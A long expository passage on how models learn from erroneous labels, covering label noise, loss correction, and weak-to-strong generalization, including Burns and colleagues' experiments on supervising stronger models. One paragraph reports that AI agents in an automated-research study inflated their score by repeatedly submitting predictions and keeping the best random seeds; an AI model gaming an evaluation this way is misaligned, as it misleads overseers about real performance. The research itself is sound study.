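A learner that samples from the oracle's labels errs on each input as often as the oracle does, so its true risk is the oracle's error rate, η. The table compares this learner with the Bayes classifier for two radiologists. One errs at random on 10 per cent of all scans. The other, described earlier, errs on 5 per cent of clear scans and 70 per cent of faint ones.

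| Oracle | True risk of the Bayes classifier | True risk of a sampler |
|---|---|---|
| Errs on 10% of all scans | 0% | 10% |
| Errs on 5% of clear and 70% of faint scans | 10% | 11.5% |

With random errors, the sampler loses the whole benefit of averaging. This fits the 58.5 per cent accuracy of Wang and colleagues' cross-entropy network on CIFAR-10 with 40 per cent random errors, which is close to the 60 per cent a sampler would achieve. With systematic errors, the sampler loses less from not averaging, and on the faint scans it does better than the Bayes classifier, because it is wrong on 70 per cent of them instead of all.

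The behaviour depends on the network and on how long it trains. It disappeared when Nakkiran and Bansal stopped training before the network had fitted the wrong labels. It also did not appear in a weaker kind of network that could not distinguish cats from dogs even with correct labels.

### When a perfect fit does little harm

In some problems, a model can fit every random error in its labels and still predict almost as well as possible. This is called benign overfitting. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when it happens for a model that adds up weighted features. If there are more features than labels, many sets of weights fit the labels exactly, and the paper's result is about the set with the smallest sum of squares, called the minimum-norm solution.

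Suppose one measurement of a nodule is informative, and d others vary slightly from scan to scan but are unrelated to the truth. The minimum-norm solution fits a random error by giving tiny weights to the uninformative measurements that are unusual in that scan. In a new scan these measurements have unrelated values, so their contributions mostly cancel. If the uninformative measurements are independent and follow a bell-shaped distribution with equal variances, n memorised errors add about n/(d − n) times the variance of one random error to the expected squared error on a new scan. With 1,000 labels, this is about 1 per cent of that variance if there are 100,000 uninformative measurements, and about 100 per cent if there are only 2,000.

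So the number of unimportant directions has to be much larger than the number of labels. These directions must also vary by similar amounts, because otherwise a few dominant ones would have to absorb all the errors. Bartlett and colleagues express this through an effective rank. For directions with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, one such rank is (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², which equals the number of directions if all the variances are equal and is close to 1 if one of them dominates. The total variance of the unimportant directions must also be small enough, or the solution will use them to fit the truth too and learn too little from the informative measurement.

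This mechanism does not remove systematic error. If the radiologist overestimates nodules that score high on the informative measurement, the model learns the overestimate through that measurement and repeats it on new scans.

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) distinguishes three outcomes for a model that fits every label. As the sample grows, the model's error may approach the best possible value, level off above it, or become so large that the model is useless. The paper finds that deep networks used in practice tend to level off, which it calls tempered overfitting. The nearest-neighbour rule does the same. Theory for such models is still limited. According to *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025), it is most complete for minimum-norm linear regression and far less developed even for linear classifiers.

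### What language models do with wrong labels

Experiments on language models have found both nearly harmless memorisation and serious damage. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5 per cent of them labelled with false answers. After about 4,000 training steps, the network gave the correct result for nearly all the falsely labelled sums. It began to memorise the false answers after about 5,000 steps, and by the end it reproduced nearly all of them while still getting nearly all new sums right. That is better than a sampler, which would get about 5 per cent of new sums wrong.

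Du and colleagues also decoded the first digit of the answer from the network's intermediate layers. For sums whose false answers the network had memorised, the digit decoded from the next-to-last layer was correct about half the time and matched the false answer about a tenth of the time. In the final layer, it almost always matched the false answer. The network apparently still did the addition and then overrode the result. The researchers caution that with more false answers, performance on new sums would eventually collapse.

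Liu and Lu found such a hidden rule even when 80 per cent of the training answers were wrong. In a network that has learned modular addition, the weights of each hidden unit form a wave. Keeping only the strongest frequency in each unit removed most of the memorised errors and gave almost perfect accuracy on new sums. But this method requires knowing what a solution to modular addition looks like. A more general way of splitting the network recovered less, and nobody has a comparable filter for networks trained on chest scans.

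Fine-tuning, the further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text, is closer to ordinary practice. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned three older models, the largest with 7 billion weights, to classify reviews as positive or negative, and flipped some of the training labels:

| Labels flipped | GPT-2 | Qwen2 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
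| None | 91.3% | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| 20% | 90.7% | 90.7% | 91.6% |
| 30% | 88.8% | 81.6% | 95.1% |
| 40% | 75.5% | 57.7% | 85.1% |

Llama-2 did better with 30 per cent of labels flipped than with none, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The drop at 40 per cent is much larger. With unlimited labels, random flips at that rate would do no lasting harm, but Qwen2 ended up slightly below the 60 per cent a sampler would score. Spelling mistakes in 40 per cent of the reviews hardly affected any of the models. The paper also cites an earlier finding that the language model BERT coped with artificial label errors but did much worse when the errors depended on the text, as people's mistakes often do.

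The choice of loss matters here too. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions. When the training set contained a small number of wrong answers, performance collapsed with cross-entropy but held up with a loss of −u, where u is the model's probability for the given answer. Apart from constants, this loss is the absolute error discussed earlier.

Wrong labels have a different effect in the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and training makes the solutions that match the labeled answer more likely. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, point out that if no solution matches a wrong label, all of them earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. A wrong label does more harm if the model sometimes produces that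 answer, because training then reinforces it.

In the experiments, which used 800 mathematics problems, wrong answer keys reduced the gain from training even though the model almost never matched them. The average score on six mathematics tests was 24.8 per cent before training. It rose to 44.5 per cent when 10 per cent of the keys were wrong, but only to 36.1 per cent when half were. With half the keys wrong, there was an early-learning phase in which the model's most common answer became more accurate on both correctly and wrongly keyed problems. The wrongly keyed problems fell behind only later. Replacing a key with the model's most common answer, once that answer was stable and becoming more common, raised the average from 36.1 to 44.9 per cent.

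### Correcting the loss

If the hospital knew how often the radiologist confuses each class with each other class, it could build this knowledge into training. The transition matrix T contains these probabilities. Its entry Tᵢⱼ is the probability that the oracle gives label j to an input of true class i, and it may vary with the input. Estimating T is a problem of its own, but suppose the hospital knows that its radiologist has this matrix:

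| | Labelled malignant | Labelled benign |
|---|---|---|
| Truly malignant | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Truly benign | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Backward correction extends the corrected loss of Natarajan and colleagues to any matrix that has an inverse. Let M and B be the model's ordinary losses on the labels "malignant" and "benign". Multiplying them by the inverse of T gives the new losses:

loss for the label "malignant" = (0.9M − 0.2B)/0.7

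loss for the label "benign" = (0.8B − 0.1M)/0.7

A truly malignant nodule gets the first label 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent of the time, so its expected loss is

[0.8(0.9M − 0.2B) + 0.2(0.8B − 0.1M)]/0.7 = 0.7M/0.7 = M

The same calculation for a benign nodule gives B. In expectation, the model therefore trains on the correct labels.

If a nodule's label is "malignant" and the model becomes ever more certain of it, M approaches zero while B, under cross-entropy, grows without limit. Because B has a minus sign in the corrected loss, the loss falls towards minus infinity. A network that can single out each scan can therefore keep lowering its loss by memorising the label.

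Forward correction changes the prediction and keeps the loss function the same. If the model gives a nodule a probability u of being malignant, the radiologist should label it malignant with probability 0.8u + 0.1(1 − u) = 0.1 + 0.7u. Training compares this probability with her label. Suppose 55 per cent of the nodules with a certain appearance are malignant. She labels 0.8 × 55% + 0.1 × 45% = 48.5 per cent of them malignant, so an uncorrected model would predict "benign". Cross-entropy on the corrected prediction is lowest when 0.1 + 0.7u = 0.485, which gives u = 0.55, the true share, so the corrected model predicts "malignant".

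### Why the exact matrix is not enough

Corrected losses often do worse than cruder methods, and many researchers have blamed poor estimates of T for this. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* by giving forward correction the exact matrix, which they knew because they had created the label errors themselves. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 800 passes through the data. Forward correction was more accurate than uncorrected training early on, but by the end its accuracy had fallen to the same poor level as the uncorrected network's.

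They explain the final level by assuming that the training set contains every possible input exactly once, each with a single label drawn at random from the oracle. A network flexible enough to treat every input separately can then minimise the loss one label at a time. For the radiologist above, the corrected loss on the label "malignant" is −log(0.1 + 0.7u), which is lowest at u = 1. On the label "benign" it is −log(0.9 − 0.7u), which is lowest at u = 0. The network therefore repeats whatever label it received, as it would without the correction.

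In the group where 55 per cent of nodules are malignant, giving every nodule the correct probability of 0.55 produces an average training loss of 0.69. Memorising each label reduces it to 0.16. With forward correction, the loss is lowest at the correct probability when many labels share one prediction, but a network that can fit each label separately gets a lower loss by predicting each one with certainty.

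How the network reaches that result also explains the early peak. Forward correction moves the network towards the probability that Bayes' rule gives for the true class, with the network's current prediction as the prior. If the network gives a nodule a 10 per cent chance of being malignant and the label is "malignant", the target is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09), or 47 per cent, whereas ordinary training aims at 100 per cent. This smaller correction gives the pattern in the other labels more influence. But once the network reaches 47 per cent, the same label raises the target to 88 per cent, and the target keeps rising. Repeated training in effect counts one label many times, as though the radiologist had read the scan afresh on each pass.

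With other matrices, the corrected network may memorise a different answer from the label. For each label, it predicts the true class whose images are most likely to receive that label. In one example from Feng and colleagues, an oracle labels 45 per cent of birds and 40 per cent of dogs "dog". A network that fully minimises the corrected loss would answer "bird" for every image labelled "dog", including the real dogs. If each class is equally likely to be mistaken for any other, the predicted class is always the label itself, and corrected and uncorrected networks should end with about the same accuracy.

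Assuming one label for every possible input makes this calculation easy, but it also removes the usual way of learning from faulty labels, which is to average over similar inputs. The argument therefore describes a network that has stopped averaging, but doesn't prove that every network will stop. Nakkiran and Bansal's experiments make this description plausible for large networks that fit every label. Feng and colleagues add that a faulty label carries less information about the truth than a correct one, however the learner processes it. That is true, but it can't by itself explain why accuracy declines during training, because the same labels contained enough information for the network to reach higher accuracy earlier.

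Two further experiments support this account. In the first, Feng and colleagues gave each image several independently drawn labels, which forces the network to average them. As the number of labels per image increased to ten, the final accuracy of forward correction rose steadily and approached that of a network trained only on the correctly labelled images. In the second, they limited the network's freedom by training only a linear classifier on features from a pretrained network. Forward correction then improved on uncorrected training, most of all when many labels were wrong, and its predicted probabilities were also more accurate.

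### Stopping early or leaving labels out

Early stopping ends training while the network still follows the general rule. It needs no transition matrix, but someone has to choose when to stop. If the radiologist's errors are random and equally frequent everywhere, the hospital can make that choice using her labels on scans held back from training. If her errors are systematic, the hospital needs gold labels. Stopping early also loses whatever the network would have learned later from rare but correctly labelled cases.

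Sample selection is meant to train the network on correctly labelled examples. Early in training, wrong labels tend to have higher losses than correct ones, so the method leaves out the examples with the highest losses. In Co-teaching, two networks choose examples for each other, which makes each network less likely to reinforce its own mistakes. DivideMix also uses two networks, but keeps the images with suspect labels and treats them as unlabelled.

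Liu and colleagues note that selection tends to keep easy examples, which teach the network little and may not be varied enough. Xu, Deng and Pang (2026) add in *NCSAM* that it can also let wrong labels through when the network is overconfident. Liu and colleagues' method, early-learning regularisation, keeps all the examples. It adds a term to the loss that rewards the network for staying close to a running average of its earlier predictions, which offsets the influence of the wrong labels. Their strongest version, ELR+, also uses two networks and Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels.

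Liu and colleagues and Feng and colleagues report these accuracies for networks trained with half the labels randomised:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, at its best moment | 79.4% | 46.7% |
| Forward correction | 79.8% | 46.6% |
| Co-teaching+, a later version of Co-teaching | 85.7% | 51.8% |
| Mixup alone | 87.1% | 57.3% |
| Forward correction with pretraining and Mixup | 88.8% | 64.9% |
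| ELR+ | 93.8% | 72.4% |
| DivideMix | 94.6% | 74.6% |

The first row is in effect early stopping with perfect hindsight, so even stopping at the ideal time falls well short of the best methods. But the table does not show that selection alone explains their lead. Mixup, which does not select examples, beats Co-teaching+ on both collections, and DivideMix combines selection with Mixup and learning from unlabelled images.

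The gains are smaller on naturally occurring label errors than on synthetic ones. Clothing1M contains a million product photographs from shopping websites, with labels generated from the surrounding text, and an estimated 38.5 per cent of the labels are wrong. Cross-entropy reaches about 69 per cent accuracy on this dataset, compared with about 72 per cent for forward correction with pretraining and Mixup, and about 75 per cent for DivideMix and ELR+.

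Early stopping and selection both rely on wrong labels being the exceptions, but the radiologist errs on 70 per cent of faint scans, so the correct labels are the exceptions there. A network that has learned her usual answers will have a high loss on the 30 per cent of faint scans she labelled correctly. Selection will discard those scans, along with most of her random slips on clear scans. The network's overall true risk may therefore fall from the sampler's 11.5 per cent to 10 per cent, but its error rate on faint scans will rise from 70 to 100 per cent.

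## Can a learner become more accurate than its oracle?

A learner can become more accurate than its oracle if it fails to copy some of the oracle's mistakes. The coarse model in the faint-scan example did so because it could not represent the pattern in the radiologist's mistakes.

An oracle that is itself a model may always give the same scan the same label, in which case it has no random error to average out. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) point out in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that the usual models of label noise don't fit this case, because each input's label is either always right or always wrong. The learner can become more accurate than the oracle only by not reproducing some of its mistakes. Researchers usually call such an oracle the teacher and the learner the student.

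### What the student inherits

For squared error, an exact formula gives how much of the teacher's error the student inherits. It applies when the student's hypothesis class consists of all weighted sums of a fixed list of features, as when a developer trains only the last layer of a network. The teacher's answer is g(x) = f(x) + e(x), where e(x) is now the teacher's whole error on input x. If ‖h‖² denotes the average of h(x)² over all inputs, the teacher's risk is ‖e‖².

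Any function h splits into a part Ph that the student can express and a remainder Qh that it cannot. Ph is the function in the student's class closest to h, and the product of an expressible part and a remainder always averages zero. With unlimited labels, the student learns Pg, the closest it can get to its teacher. Its error is

Pg − f = (Pf + Pe) − (Pf + Qf) = Pe − Qf

Since the product of Pe and Qf averages zero, their mean squares simply add up:

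student's risk = A + ‖Pe‖², where A = ‖Qf‖²

A is the part of the truth that the student cannot express, which it would get wrong even with correct labels. ‖Pe‖² is the part of the teacher's error that it can express and therefore copies. The teacher's own risk is ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖², so the student's gain over the teacher is

gain = ‖Qe‖² − A

The student filters out Qe but pays for it by losing Qf. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, derive both formulas.

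Suppose software takes three independent measurements from each scan, u, v and w, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A nodule's true diameter in millimetres is 10 + 3u + w. The teacher's label is 10 + 3u + v + 3w, so its error is v + 2w and its risk is 1 + 4 = 5. The student can use u and v but not w, and it learns 10 + 3u + v. Copying the teacher's mistaken use of v adds 1 to the student's risk, and missing the part of the true diameter that depends on w adds another 1. Its risk is therefore 2, and its gain is 4 − 1 = 3. A student that could also use w would learn the teacher's formula exactly and gain nothing.

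If the student can express the whole truth, A is zero and the gain equals ‖Qe‖². This is also the misfit, the mean squared difference between the student's answers and the teacher's, which we can measure without gold labels. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) proved that the gain is at least the misfit for any convex class that contains the true function f. A class is convex if it includes every weighted average of two of its members. Let s be the function in the class closest to the teacher g. Moving a little from s towards f stays within the class, so it cannot bring the student closer to g. The angle at s between the directions to f and g is therefore at least a right angle. This means the squared distance from f to g is at least the sum of the squared distances from s to each of them, so the teacher's risk is at least the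 student's risk plus the misfit.

When the student cannot express the true function, the misfit can overstate the gain. In the diameter example, the student and teacher differ by 3w, so the misfit is 9, but the gain is only 3. Part of the disagreement comes from what the student failed to learn about the true function. Charikar and colleagues allow for this with an error term of order √A, plus further terms that vanish as the number of labels grows. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to cross-entropy, and so to classification.

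Lang and colleagues explain the same effect for classifiers without relying on squared distances. In their example, the teacher is a crude rule that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and gives other reviews no label. A student that adds up a weight for each word can copy this rule perfectly by putting all its weight on those two words, but it then repeats every mistake and learns nothing about the remaining reviews. A linear classifier built on SentenceBERT, a network that converts text into numbers reflecting its meaning, did better than the rule and did reasonably well on reviews that contained neither word. A complaint about an "incredible" delay presumably lies close to other complaints in that representation, so a classifier that copied the rule's mistake would also get some of those complaints wrong. Their theorem requires that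 mislabelled inputs have enough correctly labelled neighbours and that the student give most neighbours the same label.

### Small models as teachers of large ones

The best-known experiments on this question come from OpenAI, where Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how well people could supervise models more capable than themselves. As a stand-in for the people, they used small language models. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels alone. They also fine-tuned the large model on correct labels to find out how well it could do. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

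PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

A student no better than its teacher has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0, and one that does as well as it would with correct labels has a PGR of 1. In a side experiment with photographs, the teacher was AlexNet, an early image classifier that was right 56.6 per cent of the time. A linear classifier on the features of a stronger network reached 64.2 per cent when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9 per cent when trained on correct ones. It therefore recovered 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap between AlexNet and the classifier trained on correct labels, a PGR of 0.42.

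The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. On 22 language classification tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap with no special precautions. On chess puzzles, the PGR could exceed 40 per cent when teacher and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest teachers. Results were worst for reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict which of several chatbot answers people prefer. Students there usually recovered about 10 per cent of the gap, and rarely more than 20.

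Burns and colleagues then tried to stop the student from copying the teacher's mistakes. They added a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where these contradict the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent, but it slightly hurt smaller students. For chess, they got better results from a chain of models, each teaching a slightly larger one. Reward modelling improved when they first trained the student on the text of the conversations without the preferences. When they also stopped training at the best moment, which they could identify only by checking against the correct labels, the student recovered 30 to 40 per cent of the gap.

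### How much the students imitated

A student that was always right would agree with its teacher exactly as often as the teacher was right. Without the confidence term, Burns and colleagues' students agreed with their teachers more often than that, so they must have copied some errors. Adding the confidence term reduced agreement mainly on examples the teacher had mislabeled.

Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones did. The projection formula alone would not predict this, since a richer class can express more of the error. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models from limited data. In practice, which of the teacher's errors a student copies seems to depend on what it learns easily during fine-tuning, which is a narrower set than what its weights could express.

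With more training, the students did pick up more of the errors. When the gap in size between teacher and student was large, accuracy on reward modelling rose and then fell before the student had seen all its examples once. The student was therefore learning patterns in the teacher's errors, not memorising repeated examples as the networks in the previous section did. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy on correct labels peaked gave a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and about 10 points higher than choosing the stopping point by agreement with the teacher.

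Burns and colleagues also varied the kind of error while keeping its frequency the same. They took features from a mid-sized language model and gave the teacher only the first few. The student had all of them, so it could copy the teacher exactly, and it barely improved on the teacher's accuracy. When they randomly flipped correct labels until they were as accurate as the teacher's, the student became much more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they flipped some of the labels from a teacher that used 300 features. The student recovered roughly that teacher's original accuracy, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

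In an extreme test, Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by adding a sentence to every question that stated the teacher's answer. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence term, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with it.

Burns and colleagues describe two ways their set-up differs from human supervision, and that test bears on the first. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, so a very capable one will probably be good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes. The large models in these experiments had no such practice in predicting small models. In the projection formula, more of a human teacher's error than of a small model's may therefore fall into Pe. The second difference is that the large models' pretraining data probably included examples of people performing similar tasks, so a few labels could be enough to bring out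 an ability the models already had. A model may have no examples of tasks beyond any human, and its ability on them may be harder to bring out. Both differences would make the measured gains too optimistic as a guide to human supervision. The photograph experiment partly answers the second concern, since the stronger network was pretrained without classification labels, but its features still came from ordinary photographs.

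Later work nearly closed the gap in one small setting. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with half a billion weights and a student with 4 billion to predict which of two chat answers is better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents, built on Claude Opus 4.6, then worked on the problem for a combined 800 hours and reached 0.97. One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how the teacher's error rate depends on the example, then uses Bayes' rule to combine each label with the student's own prediction before training. When the team tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, it gained half a percentage point, within the noise, because the untrained model's predictions on those data were too weak to correct the labels.

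The score of 0.97 also depended partly on gold labels. The agents never saw the labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR. Some exploited this by trying many random seeds and keeping the best. A person supervising a model on questions that nobody can answer would have no such score.

### Learning chess from weaker players

A student can also surpass a group of mediocre teachers. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on records of online chess games between people, with no information about ratings or which moves were good. Three models saw only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. Each model then played 300 games against a chess program to measure its rating. The models limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, but the model limited to 1500 did not surpass its teachers.

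The two models surpassed their teachers only at low values of a setting called temperature, which controls how they choose moves. Each model learns the probability that players make each move in a given position. At a temperature of 1 it samples moves in proportion to these probabilities, and near zero it almost always plays the most probable move.

Suppose three players each understand a different one of three equally common kinds of position. Each player always finds the best move in the kind they understand and picks at random from ten legal moves in the other two. Each therefore finds the best move 40 per cent of the time, since (1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 = 0.4. A model trained on all their games gives the best move a probability of 0.4 in every position and each other move a probability of about 0.07. If the model samples from these probabilities, it also finds the best move 40 per cent of the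 time, but if it always plays the most probable move, it finds the best move every time.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a model sampled at a temperature of 1 cannot beat the best player if each player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any given position. The model's expected score is then the average of the players' scores, which cannexceed the highest of them. At a low temperature, the model instead plays the move the players choose most often, so it can beat the best player only if their errors differ. If most players make the same mistake in a position, the model will repeat it every time, just as the Bayes classifier is wrong on every faint scan.

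Most positions after the opening occur only once in the data, so the model cannot take a literal vote on each one. It has to pool moves from positions that it represents as similar. Lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that a strong chess program rated best from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent. The probability of winning rose by about 2 percentage points on average, and by much more in a few positions. This is what one would expect if the main benefit came from avoiding occasional blunders.

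To explain why the third model failed, Zhang and colleagues measured how varied the players' moves were in common positions. Moves varied least in the games of the group rated up to 1500. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 is not a noisy version of one rated 2000. The explanation fits the measurements, but these cover only three groups of players and leave out most of the middle game. A separate simulation also supports the explanation. Five artificial labellers each used a distorted version of the correct rule, and a linear student beat the best of them only when their distortions were large enough and the temperature was low. Zhang and colleagues add that their effect comes only from removing errors. It gives no evidence that a model could find a solution that none of the people who taught it could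 find.

### When the student learns its teacher too well

A large network can express nearly any error its teacher makes, so its hypothesis class will filter out few of them, and something else has to keep the network from copying the teacher. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the training objective limits how much the student can improve on the teacher. In the paper's classification result, the student's error can be lower than the teacher's by at most a constant times the square root of the disagreement between them. Training reduces that disagreement, and so reduces the largest possible gain. The student also comes to share the teacher's calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If an overconfident teacher is right on only 70 per cent of the scans it calls malignant with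 90 per cent confidence, a student that imitates it closely will be overconfident in the same way.

One way to keep a student from copying its teacher's errors is to stop training early. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) analyse networks that have random hidden units and train only the output weights. The teacher has learned as well as its limited number of units allows, and the student has unlimited units. A student that trains to the end reproduces the teacher, including its errors, but it learns the simpler components of the teacher's answers faster. After time t it has learned a share 1 − e^(−ψt) of a component, where ψ is larger for simpler patterns. At t = 5, it has learned 99 per cent of a component with ψ = 1 but only 5 per cent of one with ψ = 0.01. If the truth is simple and many of the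 teacher's errors are intricate, a student that stops then has learned most of the truth but little of those errors.

Choosing when to stop training cannot bring the student's error below the square of the teacher's, on a scale where a model that always answers zero has an error of 1. A teacher with an error of 0.1 can therefore produce a student with an error of 0.01 at best. Oliveira and Paquette show that a well-chosen stopping time achieves an improvement of this order when the true function consists of patterns of a single complexity. When the function mixes simple and complex patterns, each may need a different stopping time, and the improvement can be smaller. Oliveira and Paquette's formulas describe idealised networks with very many inputs, although simulations matched them closely.

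A student may not need early stopping if it has the right number of labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a teacher and a student that use the same features and the same training rule, with no penalty on large weights, and are both trained to the end. The teacher's training labels contained random errors, which became fixed mistakes when the teacher fitted them. The student learns from m new examples labelled by the teacher. When it has fewer examples than weights, it picks the minimum-norm solution, which can vary only in the m directions its examples span. If m is too small, the student misses much of the true function, and if m is too large, it learns the teacher's mistakes. The student is more accurate than the teacher in an intermediate range of m, which depends on how noisy the teacher's training labels were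 and how unevenly the features vary. In some cases there are two separate ranges.

This reverses the usual advice to collect more labels, which assumes that each new label has its own random error. Labels from one trained teacher all contain the same mistakes. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage over the teacher, even when the student was much larger. But more labels do not always hurt. In Zeinalpour and Najafi's second model, when the student has more features than its teacher but its width is the tighter constraint, the width filters the teacher's mistakes, and extra labels only make the student's estimates more precise.

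How much a student can improve on its teacher also depends on how well the teacher was tuned. A scaling law describes how quickly a model's error falls as its training data grow, for instance in proportion to 1/√n for n labels. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with random hidden units and a penalty on large weights, called ridge regularisation. If the teacher's size and penalty are optimal, the student cannot have a faster scaling law, though its error may still be smaller by a constant factor. If the teacher fits too many of the random errors in its own labels, a student with a suitable size and penalty can always achieve a faster scaling law. If the teacher is instead too rigid to fit the true function, the student can do so in some cases. In the most favourable ones, the student's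 error falls at the best rate any method could achieve, even though the teacher's error stops falling.

So some of the student's success comes from correcting the errors of a badly tuned teacher, and a developer with the original labels could have corrected those errors by tuning the teacher properly. Oliveira and Paquette's large gains do not contradict this, because their teacher learns perfectly but is too small.

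Language models that learn by imitation face the same problem. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes training in which the student writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that a small expert gives to each word. The paper used a mathematics expert as the teacher and tested the student on other subjects. On a set of hard science questions, the student improved from 38.9 to 54.4 per cent, passing the expert's 51.8. On a test of following instructions, it fell from 26.3 to 25.9, which the paper attributes to the expert's limitations, though a change that small could be chance. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) notes that the best solution to such a matching problem is the weak teacher itself, or a target derived from it. Its alternative uses the change that training made in the small model to strengthen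 or weaken the student's own updates, so the student has no target to match.

### Why the most accurate teacher may not be the best

A teacher's accuracy doesn't determine how good its student will be, because the student filters out part of the teacher's error. For example, the student that can use u and v but not w could learn from either of two teachers. Teacher 1 is the one from the earlier example, and Teacher 2 makes a single mistake, which the student can express. A hospital could also blend the two teachers' answers, and the most accurate blend gives Teacher 1 a weight of about 18 per cent.

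| Labels from | Error | Teacher's risk | Inherited part | Student's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher 1 | v + 2w | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Teacher 2 | 1.5v | 2.25 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| Most accurate blend | 1.41v + 0.35w | 2.12 | 1.99 | 2.99 |

Teacher 1 produces the best student, even though its risk is more than twice that of either other option. Most of its error depends on w, which the student does not use. That part of the error would not harm the student, but it causes the blend to give Teacher 1 little weight.

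Li and Cai prove that weighting teachers for the accuracy of their combined labels can make the student's avoidable error, the part above A, any number of times larger than the best weighting would. They also give an example of two situations in which the teachers' average risk is 5, but the student's risk is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Knowing how strongly the teachers' errors correlate does not help, because the correlations do not reveal which part of each error the student can express. Unlabelled scans do not reveal this either, so choosing good weights requires some gold labels.

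A teacher's errors can even help a student that stops training early or has a penalty on large weights, because such a student tends to underestimate effects. If the student learns only 90 per cent of every effect and the teacher overstates each effect by 10 per cent, the student ends up at 99 per cent of the true effect, rather than the 90 per cent it would reach with correct labels.

In published experiments, more capable teachers have still usually produced better students. Burns and colleagues found this on language tasks and chess puzzles, as did Yao and colleagues with two families of small language models that learned to recognise harmless answers. But the teachers in each comparison were models of the same family and differed mainly in size, so their errors probably had a similar structure. A hospital choosing between a radiologist and a diagnostic program as the teacher would have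 less reason to assume that the student will learn the same proportion of either one's mistakes.

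## How can the oracle's errors be found without seeing the truth?

A hospital that knew how its radiologist errs could correct the loss, move the decision threshold or choose a better teacher for its model. Her labels alone do not contain this information. Suppose her measurements of a nodule average 9 mm. The nodule may be 8 mm across, with a systematic error of 1 mm, or it may be 9 mm across, with no systematic error at all. As Li and Cai point out, adding any function h to the target function f and subtracting it from the oracle's error e leaves every label unchanged:

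(f + h) + (e − h) = f + e

Hiring more radiologists does not remove the ambiguity, because one can subtract the same h from all their errors. Comparing their labels shows how their errors differ, but not what error they have in common. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for panels of models that score answers. Averaging does not remove a shared error, and a shared error causes no disagreement, so finding it requires an outside reference or further assumptions.

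### The same labels, opposite decisions

The missing information can reverse a practical decision. The following example is from Li and Cai, adapted to the nodules of the previous section. Software takes three independent measurements from each scan, u, v and w, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. A student can use u and v but not w. Two diagnostic programs estimate how far a nodule's diameter is from the average. Program 1 gives 2u + v + w, and Program 2 gives −2u + v − w. The true value is either ½u + w or its negative.

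| | Truth is ½u + w | Truth is −½u − w |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of Program 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Risk of a student trained on Program 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Risk of Program 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Risk of a student trained on Program 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Best weight for Program 1 in a blend | 5/8 | 3/8 |

The hospital would see the same scans, labels and trained students in both cases. Yet a student of Program 1 is worse than its teacher in the first case and better in the second. In each case, the best blend gives the student a risk of 2, and the other case's blend gives it a risk of 3. Without more information, the safest choice is an equal blend, which has a risk of 2.25 either way.

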